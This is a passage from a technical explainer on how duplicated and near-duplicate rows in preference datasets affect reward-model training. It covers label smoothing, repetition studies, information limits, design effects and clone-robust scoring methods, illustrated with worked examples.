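Here β is a step size between 0 and 1, unrelated to the β in DPO. With β = 0.7, the value in the paper's language-model experiments, a prediction of 0.6 after the first epoch softens the label from 1 to 0.72 for the next epoch. For pairs with many comparisons, the scores come close to the observed frequencies before the labels change much. For rare pairs, the labels soften first, and the gap stays near 0.

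To test this, Zhu and colleagues trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on a public dataset about helpful and harmless answers. A larger reward model supplied the labels and served as the true reward. With ordinary training, the loss on test data began to rise after one or two epochs, while with smoothing it fell and then levelled off. Policies trained on the ordinary reward models began to score lower on the true reward within a few thousand steps, while those trained on the smoothed ones kept improving.

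The method would do little for a file of copies, because it changes labels only once per epoch. An epoch over the 1,000 rows trains on each pair 100 times before its label softens at all. If the model's confidence has reached 99% by then, the new label is 0.993. Zhu and colleagues model the gap and the label with two differential equations. When all the recorded comparisons of a pair agree, the gap settles where 1 / (1 + e^w) = cw, with c the speed of the label divided by the speed of the gap, which is the same condition as for the L2 penalty. The model ends up 60% confident if the two speeds are equal, and 97% confident if the gap moves 100 times as fast as the label. Anyone using the method on ten pairs should delete the copies first.

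### Why language models tolerate repeated text better

Studies of *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of language-model training, seem to contradict this. In this stage, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that up to four epochs, or passes over the same text, were nearly as good as the same amount of new text. Their 8.7-billion-parameter model had only 0.5% higher loss after four passes over 44 billion tokens than after one pass over 178 billion. Gains continued up to about 16 epochs and then faded quickly.

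Heavier repetition of a small part of the data can do more damage. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on a mix of 10% repeated text and 90% unique text. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times reduced an 800-million-parameter model to about the performance of one half its size. Both fewer and more repetitions did less damage. The researchers suspect that the damage is worst when the model can memorize the repeated text but uses much of its capacity to do so.

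Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the experiment with current methods and found the same peak. For their largest model, with 344 million parameters, the worst case was somewhat over 100 repetitions, which did no better than a run without repetition that used two-thirds of the computing power. They also found the peak in a simple linear regression with duplicated rows, so it isn't specific to language models.

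The tolerable number of repetitions depends on the text and on the size of the model. According to *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026), repeating mathematical text four times caused only a small loss, whereas Wikipedia text became much less useful after two. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that a second epoch was worth 87% to 102% of new data, and that the average value of repeated tokens fell to half after roughly four to ten epochs. The cost of repetition followed a single quantity:

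z = (epochs − 1) × parameters / unique tokens

In the kind of run where four epochs do almost no harm, z is about 0.6. If the ten pairs contain 1,000 tokens, 100 passes with a 7-billion-parameter model give a z of about 700 million. The formula comes from models trained from scratch, and a reward model starts from a trained one, so this number can't be used to predict a loss. But it does put the running example far outside the conditions in which repetition was harmless. Chai and Xiong also found that showing each part of the data many times in a row was much worse than spacing the repetitions out, which is a reason to shuffle any copies that are used.

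The best case for heavy repetition comes from *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on written-out solutions to problems. With the same number of training steps, 128 epochs on 400 examples beat one epoch on 51,200 examples by 12 to 26 percentage points on mathematics and science tests, even though the model had memorized the examples and its loss on held-out examples was rising. Earlier, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 for 16 epochs and found that the held-out loss rose after the first epoch, but people preferred the answers of models trained longer.

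Kopiczko and colleagues don't know why repetition helped so much. Part of the reason may be that the models learned to finish their solutions, which they did only 24% of the time after one epoch but 89% of the time after 32. Training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones, which also suggests that the models were learning a way of working more than facts. More repetition didn't always help, though. A smaller model with 4 billion parameters averaged 29% after eight epochs but only 12% after 128.

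Ten preference pairs contain much less to learn from than those 400 examples. A written-out solution can run to thousands of tokens, and the model has to predict each one, so 400 solutions may provide a million targets or more. Ten pairs provide ten targets, each with two possible values. A model can still learn something about how solutions proceed from hundreds of passes over a long one, but once a reward model has put two answers in the right order, further passes only widen the gap between their scores.

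The size of the gap also matters more in a reward model than in a language model. A language model that is overconfident about the next word may well keep the same first choice, but a reward model's scores are used directly to train the policy. In Zhu and colleagues' formula for the best policy under a penalty for moving away from the starting point, a score gap of w multiplies the odds of the better-scored answer over the other by e^(λw), where a larger λ means a weaker penalty. With λ = 1, a gap of 1 multiplies those odds by 2.7, while the gap of 6.9 that long training produces from the same judgment multiplies them by about 1,000.

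## How much information the extra rows contain

A thousand rows made from ten pairs still record ten judgments. Whether the other 990 rows add anything depends on where they came from. Most preference files don't record that, and they store a copy in the same three columns (prompt, chosen response and rejected response) as a new human judgment.

### Four ways to add a row

In the egg pair, one person preferred the answer that gave a cooking time over "Boil it until it is done." There are four ways to add another row: with new text, a new judgment, both or neither.

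| Added row | New text | New judgment | What a reward model can learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | No | No | Nothing that the seed did not already contain |
| Variant with an inherited label | Yes | No | That the change of wording makes no difference, if this is true |
| Second person's judgment of the same pair | No | Yes | How widely people share the preference |
| New pair with a new judgment | Yes | Yes | What people prefer in another case |

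A second person's judgment of the same pair adds information, even though the text is the same. If eight out of ten people prefer the answer with the cooking time, the best-fitting score gap is ln(8/2), or about 1.4, whereas copies of one judgment all agree and so set no limit on the gap. But a hundred people's judgments of the egg pair would not show which answer about South Africa is better.

Another person's judgments add more information when people differ more. Ouyang and colleagues divided InstructGPT's labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the unseen group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had trained on. Most of what they learned carried over to new people, at least among contractors hired for the same job. For a small project that wants to rank answers to new questions,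 a new pair is probably more useful than a second opinion on an old one. Second opinions are needed to find out which of the ten preferences people disagree about.

### Why processing the seeds cannot add preferences

Information theory has a general result about data made from other data, the data-processing inequality. Let P stand for people's preferences, S for the ten seeds with their labels, and R for the finished file of 1,000 rows. Suppose a program makes R from S, using only random choices that are unrelated to P. Then P can influence R only by way of S, which is written P → S → R, and

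I(P; R) ≤ I(P; S)

Here I(A; B) is the mutual information between A and B, the number of bits by which knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. In words, the rows cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the seeds do.

The proof takes two lines. The information that S and R hold together can be split up in either order:

I(P; S, R) = I(P; S) + I(P; R | S) = I(P; R) + I(P; S | R)

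Given the seeds, the rows add only random choices unrelated to P, so I(P; R | S) is zero. The last term, I(P; S | R), cannot be negative, and the inequality follows. For exact copies, the two sides are equal because deleting duplicates recovers the seeds. Variants can contain less information about P than the seeds, for instance if every rewording of the egg answer omits the six minutes and the original row is no longer in the file.

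A label has two possible values, so it holds at most one bit. Given the texts, ten labels hold at most 10 bits, while 1,000 separate judgments could hold up to 1,000. Disagreement between labelers lowers both figures. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time, as they would if each independently sided with the majority 84% of the time. With no prior hint of which answer is better, a label that matches the majority 84% of the time provides about 0.36 bits about the majority's preference, and ten such labels provide fewer than four.

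Developers use synthetic data successfully, although the inequality, taken literally, seems to imply that such data is never useful. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses this conflict. One of its examples is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero used no human games, only the rules and a learning algorithm, both of which are short, so by the usual measures it acquired almost no information. Finzi and colleagues trace the problem to an assumption in those measures that whoever receives the data has unlimited computing power and can work out every consequence at once.

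Their alternative measure, epiplexity, sets a limit T on computing time. Among all programs P that run within the limit, it looks for the one that gives the shortest total description of the data X:

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the expected number of bits needed to write down the data with the program's help, where P(X) is the probability that the program assigns to the data. Epiplexity is the length of the best program, and it measures the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract. Random noise has almost no epiplexity because no program helps to predict it. Highly repetitive data also has little, because a short program covers the repetition. Unlike the older measures, epiplexity can increase through computation.

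So variants may still help a real reward model. A model with unlimited computing power could infer from one seed and a rule about typos how to treat every misspelled version, but an actual network may need to train on some of them. However, no amount of computation on the ten seeds can settle whether people would rather have a short answer about eggs or a thorough one. AlphaZero could learn from its own games because the rules determine who won each one, but no such rule exists for this preference. Finzi and colleagues also caution that epiplexity doesn't measure whether the structure is relevant to a particular task.

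### What variants do carry

The inequality requires random choices that are unrelated to people's preferences, and the author's choice of variations doesn't quite meet this condition. Someone who adds typos to the prompts and keeps the labels, for example, assumes that the typos don't change which answer people prefer. If A stands for the author's assumptions about preferences, the limit becomes I(P; R) ≤ I(P; S, A), which can be higher than I(P; S).

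An author who makes new rows by adding "Good question!" to both answers in a pair assumes that the phrase doesn't affect which answer is better. That assumption is a single piece of information, however many rows apply it, and it can be wrong. The extra rows repeat it without testing it. Similarly, filling a template's slots from a table of countries and capitals adds 200 facts about geography, but every resulting row expresses the same preference for an answer that names the capital.

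Assumptions of this kind can still be worth teaching. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 transformations to the pairs in RewardBench, including paraphrases, typos and extra spaces around punctuation. The transformations were meant to preserve which answer was better, yet leading reward models often reversed their ranking, and the accuracy of some fell below the 50% expected from guessing. The paper then compared a standard reward model with two alternatives. One was also trained on paraphrases, and the other had an extra loss term that pulled together the scores of a text and its paraphrase. The table gives the accuracy of each model on the original and transformed pairs.

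| Training | Chat, original | Chat, transformed | Safety, original | Safety, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 78.3% | 84.6% | 75.3% |
| Paraphrases added | 93.0% | 80.8% | 79.8% | 72.6% |
| Scores pulled together | 90.5% | 82.6% | 78.9% | 73.1% |

On chat, adding paraphrases raised accuracy on the transformed pairs by 2.5 points with little downside. On safety, the model trained with paraphrases lost less accuracy when the pairs were transformed, but only because it started lower, and the standard model still scored highest on the transformed pairs. Accuracy on two other categories rose by about half a point and one point. Training on paraphrases therefore made the model modestly more stable, including against changes it had not trained on. With ten seed pairs, it should at most make scores steadier on questions much like those ten.

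A language model that rewords the seeds also adds information, because it was trained on far more text than the author wrote. Its paraphrase may mention, for example, that cooks often cool eggs in ice water, which makes the row richer. It also tends to make changes such as adding a polite opening or lengthening short answers. Many such models have been through RLHF, so their wording reflects what other labelers liked. The file then contains traces of those labelers' preferences under the author's labels. It is hard to tell which parts of a row come from which source.

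### What 1,000 related rows are worth

Medical and educational researchers have a similar problem when they study patients from the same clinic or students from the same class. These people resemble each other, so 1,000 patients from ten clinics provide less information than 1,000 patients chosen separately. Survey statisticians call this loss the design effect, a term Leslie Kish introduced in 1965.

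The size of the loss depends on the intra-cluster correlation ρ. *Statistical Considerations for the Design and Analysis of Pragmatic Trials*, a guide for medical researchers, defines it as the variance between clusters divided by the total variance, between and within clusters. If all members of a cluster are identical, ρ is 1. If they are no more alike than members of different clusters, ρ is 0. The variance of the sum of m observations from one cluster, each with variance σ², is

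mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²

because each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different observations contributes a covariance of ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of their mean, (σ²/m)·[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. The expression in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of rows N by it gives the effective sample size:

effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

In the running example, each seed is a cluster, with N = 1,000 and m = 100.

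| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size of 1,000 rows | Ceiling with ten seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 91.7 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 19.8 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 90.1 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10 |

If the number of seeds n stays fixed while the number of rows per seed m grows, the effective sample size nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) approaches a ceiling of n/ρ. With ten seeds and ρ = 0.5, the ceiling is 20, and going from 100 to 1,000 rows per seed raises the effective sample size from 19.8 to 19.98. Adding an eleventh seed while keeping 100 rows per seed raises it from 19.8 to 21.8, which is more than any number of additional variants of the first ten could achieve.

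The last row of the table usually applies to a file with inherited labels. All 100 rows have the same label by construction, so ρ is 1 for any question about the judgments themselves. It would be lower if a person judged every variant afresh and sometimes changed the verdict. It could also be lower for something that varies with the wording, such as whether a finished reward model ranks each row correctly. The formula is exact only for an average over clusters of equal size. A neural network's weights are not an average, so the effective sample size is only a rough guide for training.

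Even low correlations matter when clusters are large. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most values in practice lie between 0 and 0.20. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) describes a planned trial of support for breastfeeding mothers, with 20 teams of midwives offering the support and 20 not offering it. To detect a rise in breastfeeding from 40% to 50% with 80% probability, a trial that assigned women individually would need 385 in each group. A trial that assigns whole teams can match this only if the number of teams per group is greater than 385 × ρ. At ρ = 0.005 that threshold is about 2, so 20 teams are plenty. At ρ = 0.07 it is about 27, so 20 teams are too few, however many mothers each team has. By the same check, a project that needs the precision of 100 independent comparisons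 needs more than 50 seeds if ρ is 0.5.

Software that treats every row as independent will report far too much precision. Suppose a second person reads the ten seeds and agrees with eight of the labels. The agreement rate is 80%, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10), or 12.6 percentage points. In the file of copies, the same person agrees with 800 of the 1,000 rows, and using 1,000 in the formula gives a standard error of 1.26 points. The 95% confidence interval then appears to run from about 77.5% to 82.5%, but the interval based on the ten judgments runs from about 44% to 97%.

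The difference affects what a dataset can show. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for comparing two language models by votes. If people prefer one of them with probability 0.5 + δ, detecting this with 90% probability takes about 2.63/δ² independent votes. About a thousand votes are enough to detect a preference of 55 to 45. With ten votes, an exact calculation shows that only a preference of about 95 to 5 would be detected as reliably. Someone using the running example to learn whether people like answers that cite sources would seem to have a thousand independent votes but would actually have ten.

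Independent rows also protect against labeling mistakes. Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels at random in four public preference datasets, and reward models trained on them kept between 79% and 95% of the accuracy they had reached with clean labels. Errors scattered over thousands of different comparisons partly cancel. But a wrong label on one of the ten seeds is repeated in every row made from that seed, and the file may contain no other rows on the same subject to offset it.

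### Related comparisons in two real datasets

InstructGPT's training data is a milder case of the same problem. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons, but many of them follow from others. If the labeler puts A above B and B above C, the row "A beats C" adds no information. The eight comparisons between neighbors in the ranking determine all 36 rows. There are 9! possible rankings, so one ranking holds at most log₂(9!), or about 18.5 bits, roughly half of the 36 bits that 36 independent comparisons could hold.

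The rows were therefore far more informative than copies, but they were still correlated enough to cause the overfitting that Ouyang and colleagues saw after one pass over the shuffled comparisons. The running example has more rows per cluster, and those rows are more strongly correlated.

Lee looked for the same problem in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. For pairs of models with at least 200 votes, more than 99.9% of the prompts occurred only once per pair, and one prompt occurred twice. Standard errors that allowed for correlation between votes on the same prompt were practically the same as ordinary ones, so treating votes as independent was justified for these comparisons.

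The result depends on how one identifies repeated prompts. Lee used the question numbers supplied with the data, but two users who type the same riddle may well get different numbers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of Chatbot Arena, examined 197,217 single-turn conversations as they arrived, because the site's released data has already been deduplicated. Between November 2024 and April 2025, removing repeats eliminated 20.14% of prompts on average and 26.5% in the worst month. In January, 7.3% of the December prompts appeared again word for word.

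Repeated prompts in the Arena reduce the variety of questions, but they are less of a problem than copied rows because each comes with a new vote and often with answers from different models. When each prompt has only one vote per pair of models, nobody can tell whether a surprising result reflects an unusual prompt or an unusual voter. Lee reports zero variance within prompts for the Arena, probably only because there was nothing to compare. MT-Bench has a fixed set of questions with several human judgments on each, which makes it possible to separate the effects of prompts and voters.

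### Measuring redundancy

The easiest check is to count distinct prompts, distinct pairs of answers and distinct judgments. If the file contains only exact copies of ten seed pairs, each count is ten. If it contains variants, the first two counts can reach 1,000 while the third stays at ten. Finding the third count requires a column that records which seed each row came from, which is easy to add when a program generates the rows but hard to reconstruct afterwards.

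Without that record, one has to look for similar texts. Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt. This would catch a variant with extra words at the end but miss one with a typo in the first word. A more flexible method uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted two prompts as near-duplicates if their cosine was above 0.95. This looser criterion raised the overlap between December and January from 7.3% to 9%.

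Rows with different prompts can still express the same preference. The questions about France and Italy do, but a strict threshold might count them as distinct because they name different countries. A measure closer to how a reward model learns would compare rows by the chosen answer's hidden state minus the rejected answer's. Rows whose differences point in nearly the same direction push the linear head in nearly the same direction.

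Embeddings can also show how much the two answers within a row differ. Shen and colleagues labeled pairs "high information" if the cosine similarity between the two answers was below 0.8. Training on these pairs instead of a random sample of the same size often helped a model with 350 million parameters but made little difference to models with a billion or more. Therefore, a strong contrast within each pair is a weak indicator of a dataset's value. In the running example, the rejected answers were written to be clearly worse, so the dataset would score well on this measure, and all 100 copies of a seed would score equally well.

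Another approach treats training as compression. In prequential coding, one of the methods Finzi and colleagues use, the model goes through the data once, and the program records the loss on each item before training on it. The sum of these losses, converted to bits, is the length of a code for the data. For the labels in a file of copies, a fast learner's loss would be about one bit on the first row from each seed and very little after that, for a total not far above 10 bits. Real training is slower and would give a higher total, so the result is an upper limit on the information in the labels.

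The most direct test is a learning curve, which shows how accuracy on new pairs changes with the amount of training data. Shen and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a preference dataset report how much better training on the full set works than training on 10% to 25% of it. In their tests, doubling the data helped most on a safety dataset, adding 2.4 to 4.7 points depending on the model. In the running example, a random 10% of the rows would almost certainly include some version of every seed, so the remaining 90% should add very little.

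A flat curve can also mean that the model has already learned all it can from a varied dataset. Two accuracy curves can separate these explanations. One adds seeds while keeping the number of rows per seed fixed, and the other adds rows per seed while keeping the seeds fixed. If accuracy rises along the first curve and stays level along the second, the extra rows are redundant. Both curves need test pairs from seeds that the model has not trained on. At around 80% accuracy, a standard error of 3 points requires about 180 independent test pairs, so ten hand-written pairs are too few for this comparison.

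## How near-copies change which answers score highest

Adding a near-copy of an answer to preference data can change which of the other answers scores highest, even though the near-copy contains almost no new information about people's preferences. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved this for the standard way of fitting Bradley-Terry scores in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. They call the near-copy an approximate clone, an answer so close to another in the dataset that people value the two almost equally. Replacing one adjective with a synonym would usually produce one.

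### Scores follow the average win rate

Suppose a dataset has m answers to one prompt, and people have compared every answer with every other often enough to show what share of them prefers x to y. The average win rate of x is

AWR(x) = (1/m) · Σ p(x beats y)

where the sum runs over all m answers y, and x counts as beating itself half the time. Voting theorists know nearly the same quantity as the Borda count, after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it in the 18th century. In a Borda election, a candidate gets one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower.

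The standard fit looks for the scores that minimize the Bradley-Terry loss plus an L2 penalty, which here applies to the scores themselves. At the minimum, the slope of this total is zero for every score. Rearranging that condition gives

AWR(x) = c · r(x) + (1/m) · Σ σ(r(x) − r(y))

where c is a positive constant that depends on the strength of the penalty. The left side is the average win rate in the data, and the last term is the average win rate that the scores predict. For any number t, let f(t) = c · t + (1/m) · Σ σ(t − r(y)). This function always rises with t, and every answer satisfies AWR(x) = f(r(x)). An answer with a higher average win rate therefore has a higher score, and the fit ranks the answers exactly by their average win rates.

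*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of voting theory applied to AI training, traces the equation without a penalty to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. The equation assumes that each answer can have any score, independently of the others.

### Duplicating the worst answer

Suppose people prefer answer A to B 65% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 80% of the time. The last column shows the averages after someone adds one clone of C.

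| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate | With a clone of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.583 | 0.5875 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.6125 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.367 | 0.40 |

Duplicating C, the worst answer, gives B the highest score, even though people's preferences are unchanged and A still beats every other answer head to head. This happens because A and B are now each compared with C twice as often, and B beats C more often than A does. With C set to 0 and no penalty in the fit, A scores 0.92 and B scores 0.78 before the duplication, and A scores 0.79 and B scores 0.90 after it.

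Adding a clone of C has the same effect on the loss as doubling the weight of every comparison with C, so it is a form of the unequal copying described earlier. The answers that gain most are those that do best against the duplicated answer, which itself gains little. C rises only because it ties with its own clone, and a clone of A would lower A's average from 0.583 to 0.5625. A clone of B would widen A's lead over B.

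Training a policy on these scores can enlarge the error. If the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weak enough that training scales score gaps by 10 in the exponent, training on the original scores multiplies the odds of A against B by about 4. With the clone in the data, training instead multiplies the odds of B against A by about 3.

### When no single set of scores fits

The reversal can happen only when no single set of scores can reproduce the win rates. In the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap between two answers equals the log-odds ln(p / (1 − p)), and the A–B and B–C gaps must add up to the A–C gap. In the example, the first two gaps are 0.62 and 1.39, which add up to 2.01. That implies 88% of people prefer A to C, but only 60% do.

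If one set of scores did fit, clones could not change the order of the answers. Of any two answers, the one with the higher score would do better against every opponent, so it would have the higher average whatever the mix of opponents. The penalty might still shift the scores slightly without changing their order.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) measures the misfit by adding the log-odds of A over B, B over C, and C over A. The sum is zero whenever scores can fit the three win rates. Here it is 0.62 + 1.39 − 0.41 = 1.60.

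Such win rates can come from people who are each perfectly consistent but disagree with one another. The following four groups produce exactly the percentages in the example:

| Share of people | Order of preference |
|---|---|
| 60% | A, B, C |
| 20% | B, C, A |
| 15% | C, B, A |
| 5% | C, A, B |

Sixty percent of people rank A first and 35% rank it last, while only 5% rank B last. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the Borda count favors answers that are broadly acceptable over answers that divide people. That could justify choosing B over A if the choice depended on what people think of the answers, but in the example it depends on how many versions of C the dataset contains.

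### Robustness to approximate clones

A voting rule is independent of clones if adding duplicates of a candidate cannot change who wins, except by replacing one duplicate with another. Nicolaus Tideman introduced this requirement in 1987, and the Borda count doesn't meet it. Procaccia and colleagues adapted it to reward models, where near-copies are more common than exact copies and every score matters, not just the winner's.

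They treat each answer as a point in a space where nearby points are similar answers. A fitting method is robust to approximate clones if, for every set of answers and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 with the following property. Whenever someone adds an answer x′ within ε of an existing answer x,

- the new scores of x and x′ differ by at most δ, and
- the score of every answer that was already there changes by at most δ.

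The definition covers only datasets in which the observed win rates equal the true ones. With fewer comparisons, judgments about a clone can still be useful because they add information about how people value the original.

The standard fit isn't robust in this sense, as a counterexample shows. In it, 40% of people rank three answers a, b, c, 30% rank them c, a, b, and 30% rank them b, c, a. They choose with some randomness, preferring their first choice to their second about 91% of the time. Before cloning, a leads b by 0.53 to 0.50 in average win rate. After an exact clone of c is added, b leads a by about 0.54 to 0.51. The clone is at distance zero from the original, so a smaller ε could not prevent the change.

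Exact clones are easy to handle because a program can merge identical answers and pool their comparisons before fitting. For near-copies, someone first has to decide how close two answers must be to count as the same.

### Descriptions of Paris

To see the effect in a trained network, Procaccia and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, write short descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance. The same model then played three types of annotator:

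| Share | Really likes | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

Each row was made by drawing two topics at random, generating a description for each, and asking a randomly chosen annotator which description was better. A second dataset added a fourth topic, "restaurants", which is close to a clone of "food". Each dataset had 1,000 rows.

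If the simulated annotators always follow their instructions, 70% prefer romance to art, 70% prefer art to food, and 60% prefer food to romance. The expected average win rates are then:

| Dataset | Romance | Art | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three topics | 0.533 | 0.500 | 0.467 |
| With restaurants added | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.475 |

The trained reward models showed the same reversal. Procaccia and colleagues converted the descriptions to embeddings, trained a small network on each dataset and averaged the results of 20 runs. Romance had the highest mean score without the clones, and art had the highest with them. Art gained because most annotators prefer it to food, and cloning raised the share of descriptions about food from a third to about half.

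The experiment was designed to illustrate one failure, and its designers acknowledge that it doesn't show how often clones cause problems in practice. A model asked simply to describe Paris might write more balanced answers, which would not fall into such distinct groups. The size of the effect also depends on the annotators' preferences, and here a language model stood in for the annotators.

The theory also assumes many comparisons for every pair of answers. In the experiment, as in much real data, each answer appears in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar answers and treating each group as a single alternative, so that each alternative has more comparisons. Some groups could then be clones of each other.

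### Sharing one weight among near-copies

To correct the standard fit, they give every answer a weight w and multiply the loss on each comparison by the weights of its two answers. They also weight the penalty. An answer's weight is the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. Answers in a crowded region split that region between them, so each gets a smaller weight than an isolated answer.

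They illustrate this by placing three answers at corners of a square with sides of length 1, then adding a clone at (0.9, 1), close to the corner at (1, 1).

| Answer | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| Clone at (0.9, 1) | none | 0.395 |

The clone and its original together have a weight of 0.42, not far from the 0.375 that the original had alone, and the other two weights barely change. In the example with A, B and C, suppose each answer starts with a weight of 1/3 and the clone takes half of C's. A's weighted win rate is then

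0.5/3 + 0.65/3 + 0.6/6 + 0.6/6 = 0.583

which is the same as without the clone. B's also stays at 0.55, so A remains on top.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones if people's valuations change only gradually between nearby answers. Adding a clone at distance ε changes any score by at most a constant times √ε. If the answers already have equal weights, the weighted fit gives the same scores as the standard one. In the Paris experiment, it gave each topic roughly the same mean score with and without the restaurant descriptions.

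The square also shows a weakness of these weights, because the clone is only 0.1 from its original but has almost 16 times the weight. Moving the clone closer increases this ratio. Just beside the corner, the clone takes nearly the whole region, but exactly on the corner the two split it evenly. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, object to this sudden jump and to the very different weights of close neighbors. The unequal split does little harm when there are many comparisons, since people judge the two answers almost identically. But most preference data has only one judgment per answer, so one person's opinion would count almost 16 times as much as another's.

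Berriaud and Wattenhofer designed their own weights mainly for benchmarks that combine many tasks, where similar tasks can distort the total. They show that three reasonable demands are incompatible:

- answers in symmetrical positions get equal weights;
- a group of clones keeps the total weight of the answer it replaces;
- near neighbors get nearly equal weights.

They relax the second demand, requiring only that a new clone leave the weights of distant items almost unchanged. They then construct weights that meet this relaxed set of demands for ordinary geometric spaces.

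### What counts as close in text

Unlike the square, text has no obvious boundary or measure of distance. Procaccia and colleagues represented each description of Paris as a list of 1,500 numbers and used a 1,500-dimensional cube as their space. They note that many points in that cube may not correspond to any reasonable answer. When they repeated the test with a smaller space near the observed answers, romance again stayed in first place. They also had to estimate the weights from 100,000 random points, about 50 for each of the 2,000 descriptions in a dataset.

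Distance between embeddings may not match what people care about. Many embeddings would probably place "leave it for six minutes" close to "leave it for sixty minutes", but only the first is right for a soft-boiled egg. Two answers that people value equally may be far apart because one is formal and the other chatty. A garbled answer can also get a large weight because nothing else in the data is close to it.

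Halpern and colleagues, who include the three researchers behind the weighted fit, say its guarantee depends on the chosen embedding, distance and space. In their view, the method replaces finding duplicates with specifying when two answers are close. They expect near-copies to be common because a language model's answers tend to cluster around a few ideas and styles. The number of versions of each idea then partly depends on how someone sampled and filtered the answers.

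A coarser representation could merge near-copies automatically, but it might also merge answers that people value differently. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts, one from distinctions the representation discards and one from preferences that no single set of scores can fit. Under mild conditions, a finer representation lowers their bound on the first part and raises their bound on the second. In experiments on three real preference datasets, an intermediate level of detail often gave the lowest total.

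Other methods don't use scores. One is the maximal lottery, a probability distribution over answers that no other distribution beats in average majority margin. With A, B and C, it always picks A, because A beats each of the others directly. Adding a clone of C doesn't change this. Halpern and colleagues report that maximal lotteries withstand exact clones in general, but that a near-copy can change them however close it is to the original.

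### When the model reverses a unanimous preference

So far, each answer could have any score. Under that assumption, if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer always gets the higher score. A real reward model computes all its scores with the same weights, and near-copies can then cause a different kind of error. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) study how shared weights can break this guarantee, building on a 2024 result by Ge and colleagues.

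Their simplest case needs only one judge. Suppose three answers have two features each: a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.01, 0.01), which is a near-copy of b. The judge values an answer by adding half its first feature to its second, so a is worth 0.5, c is worth 0.005 and b is worth 0. The reward model also weights the two features, but the squares of its weights must add up to 1.

In the first feature, a differs from b and c by about 1. The features of b and c differ by only 0.01, so the loss on that pair stays near 0.693 whatever the weights are. Minimizing the total loss therefore puts almost all the weight on the first feature. This gives b a score of 0 and c a score of about −0.01, the reverse of the judge's preference.

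Disagreement between judges can keep the weights small even without an explicit limit, because a large score gap in either direction increases the loss when judges disagree about a pair. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a fit to three judges' preferences can reverse a unanimous preference, even if the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitable limits on its parameters. They conjecture that the result extends to transformers. They chose the positions of the answers to produce the failure, so their proofs don't show how common it is.

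Hollender and Kraiczy also found that a fitted linear reward model agrees with every unanimous preference if the differences between compared answers cover all directions evenly and all have the same length, provided that at least two judges differ. Covering all directions evenly isn't enough if the lengths vary. Even when all these conditions are met, the model can contradict a majority, which may be acceptable when the aim is a compromise. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest rescaling all differences to the same length, checking which directions dominate, and then reweighting the comparisons or collecting more.

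### Choosing which seeds get more variants

In the running example, each prompt has only a chosen and a rejected answer, so a clone of one is never compared with a third answer, and the reversal with A, B and C can't occur in that form. It can occur once an author writes several answers to one prompt. Bad answers are easy to write, so the author may add ten vague versions of C but only one version each of A and B. At the win rates above, A's average would be 0.60 and B's 0.74, so B would win mainly by being better than answers that nobody was considering.

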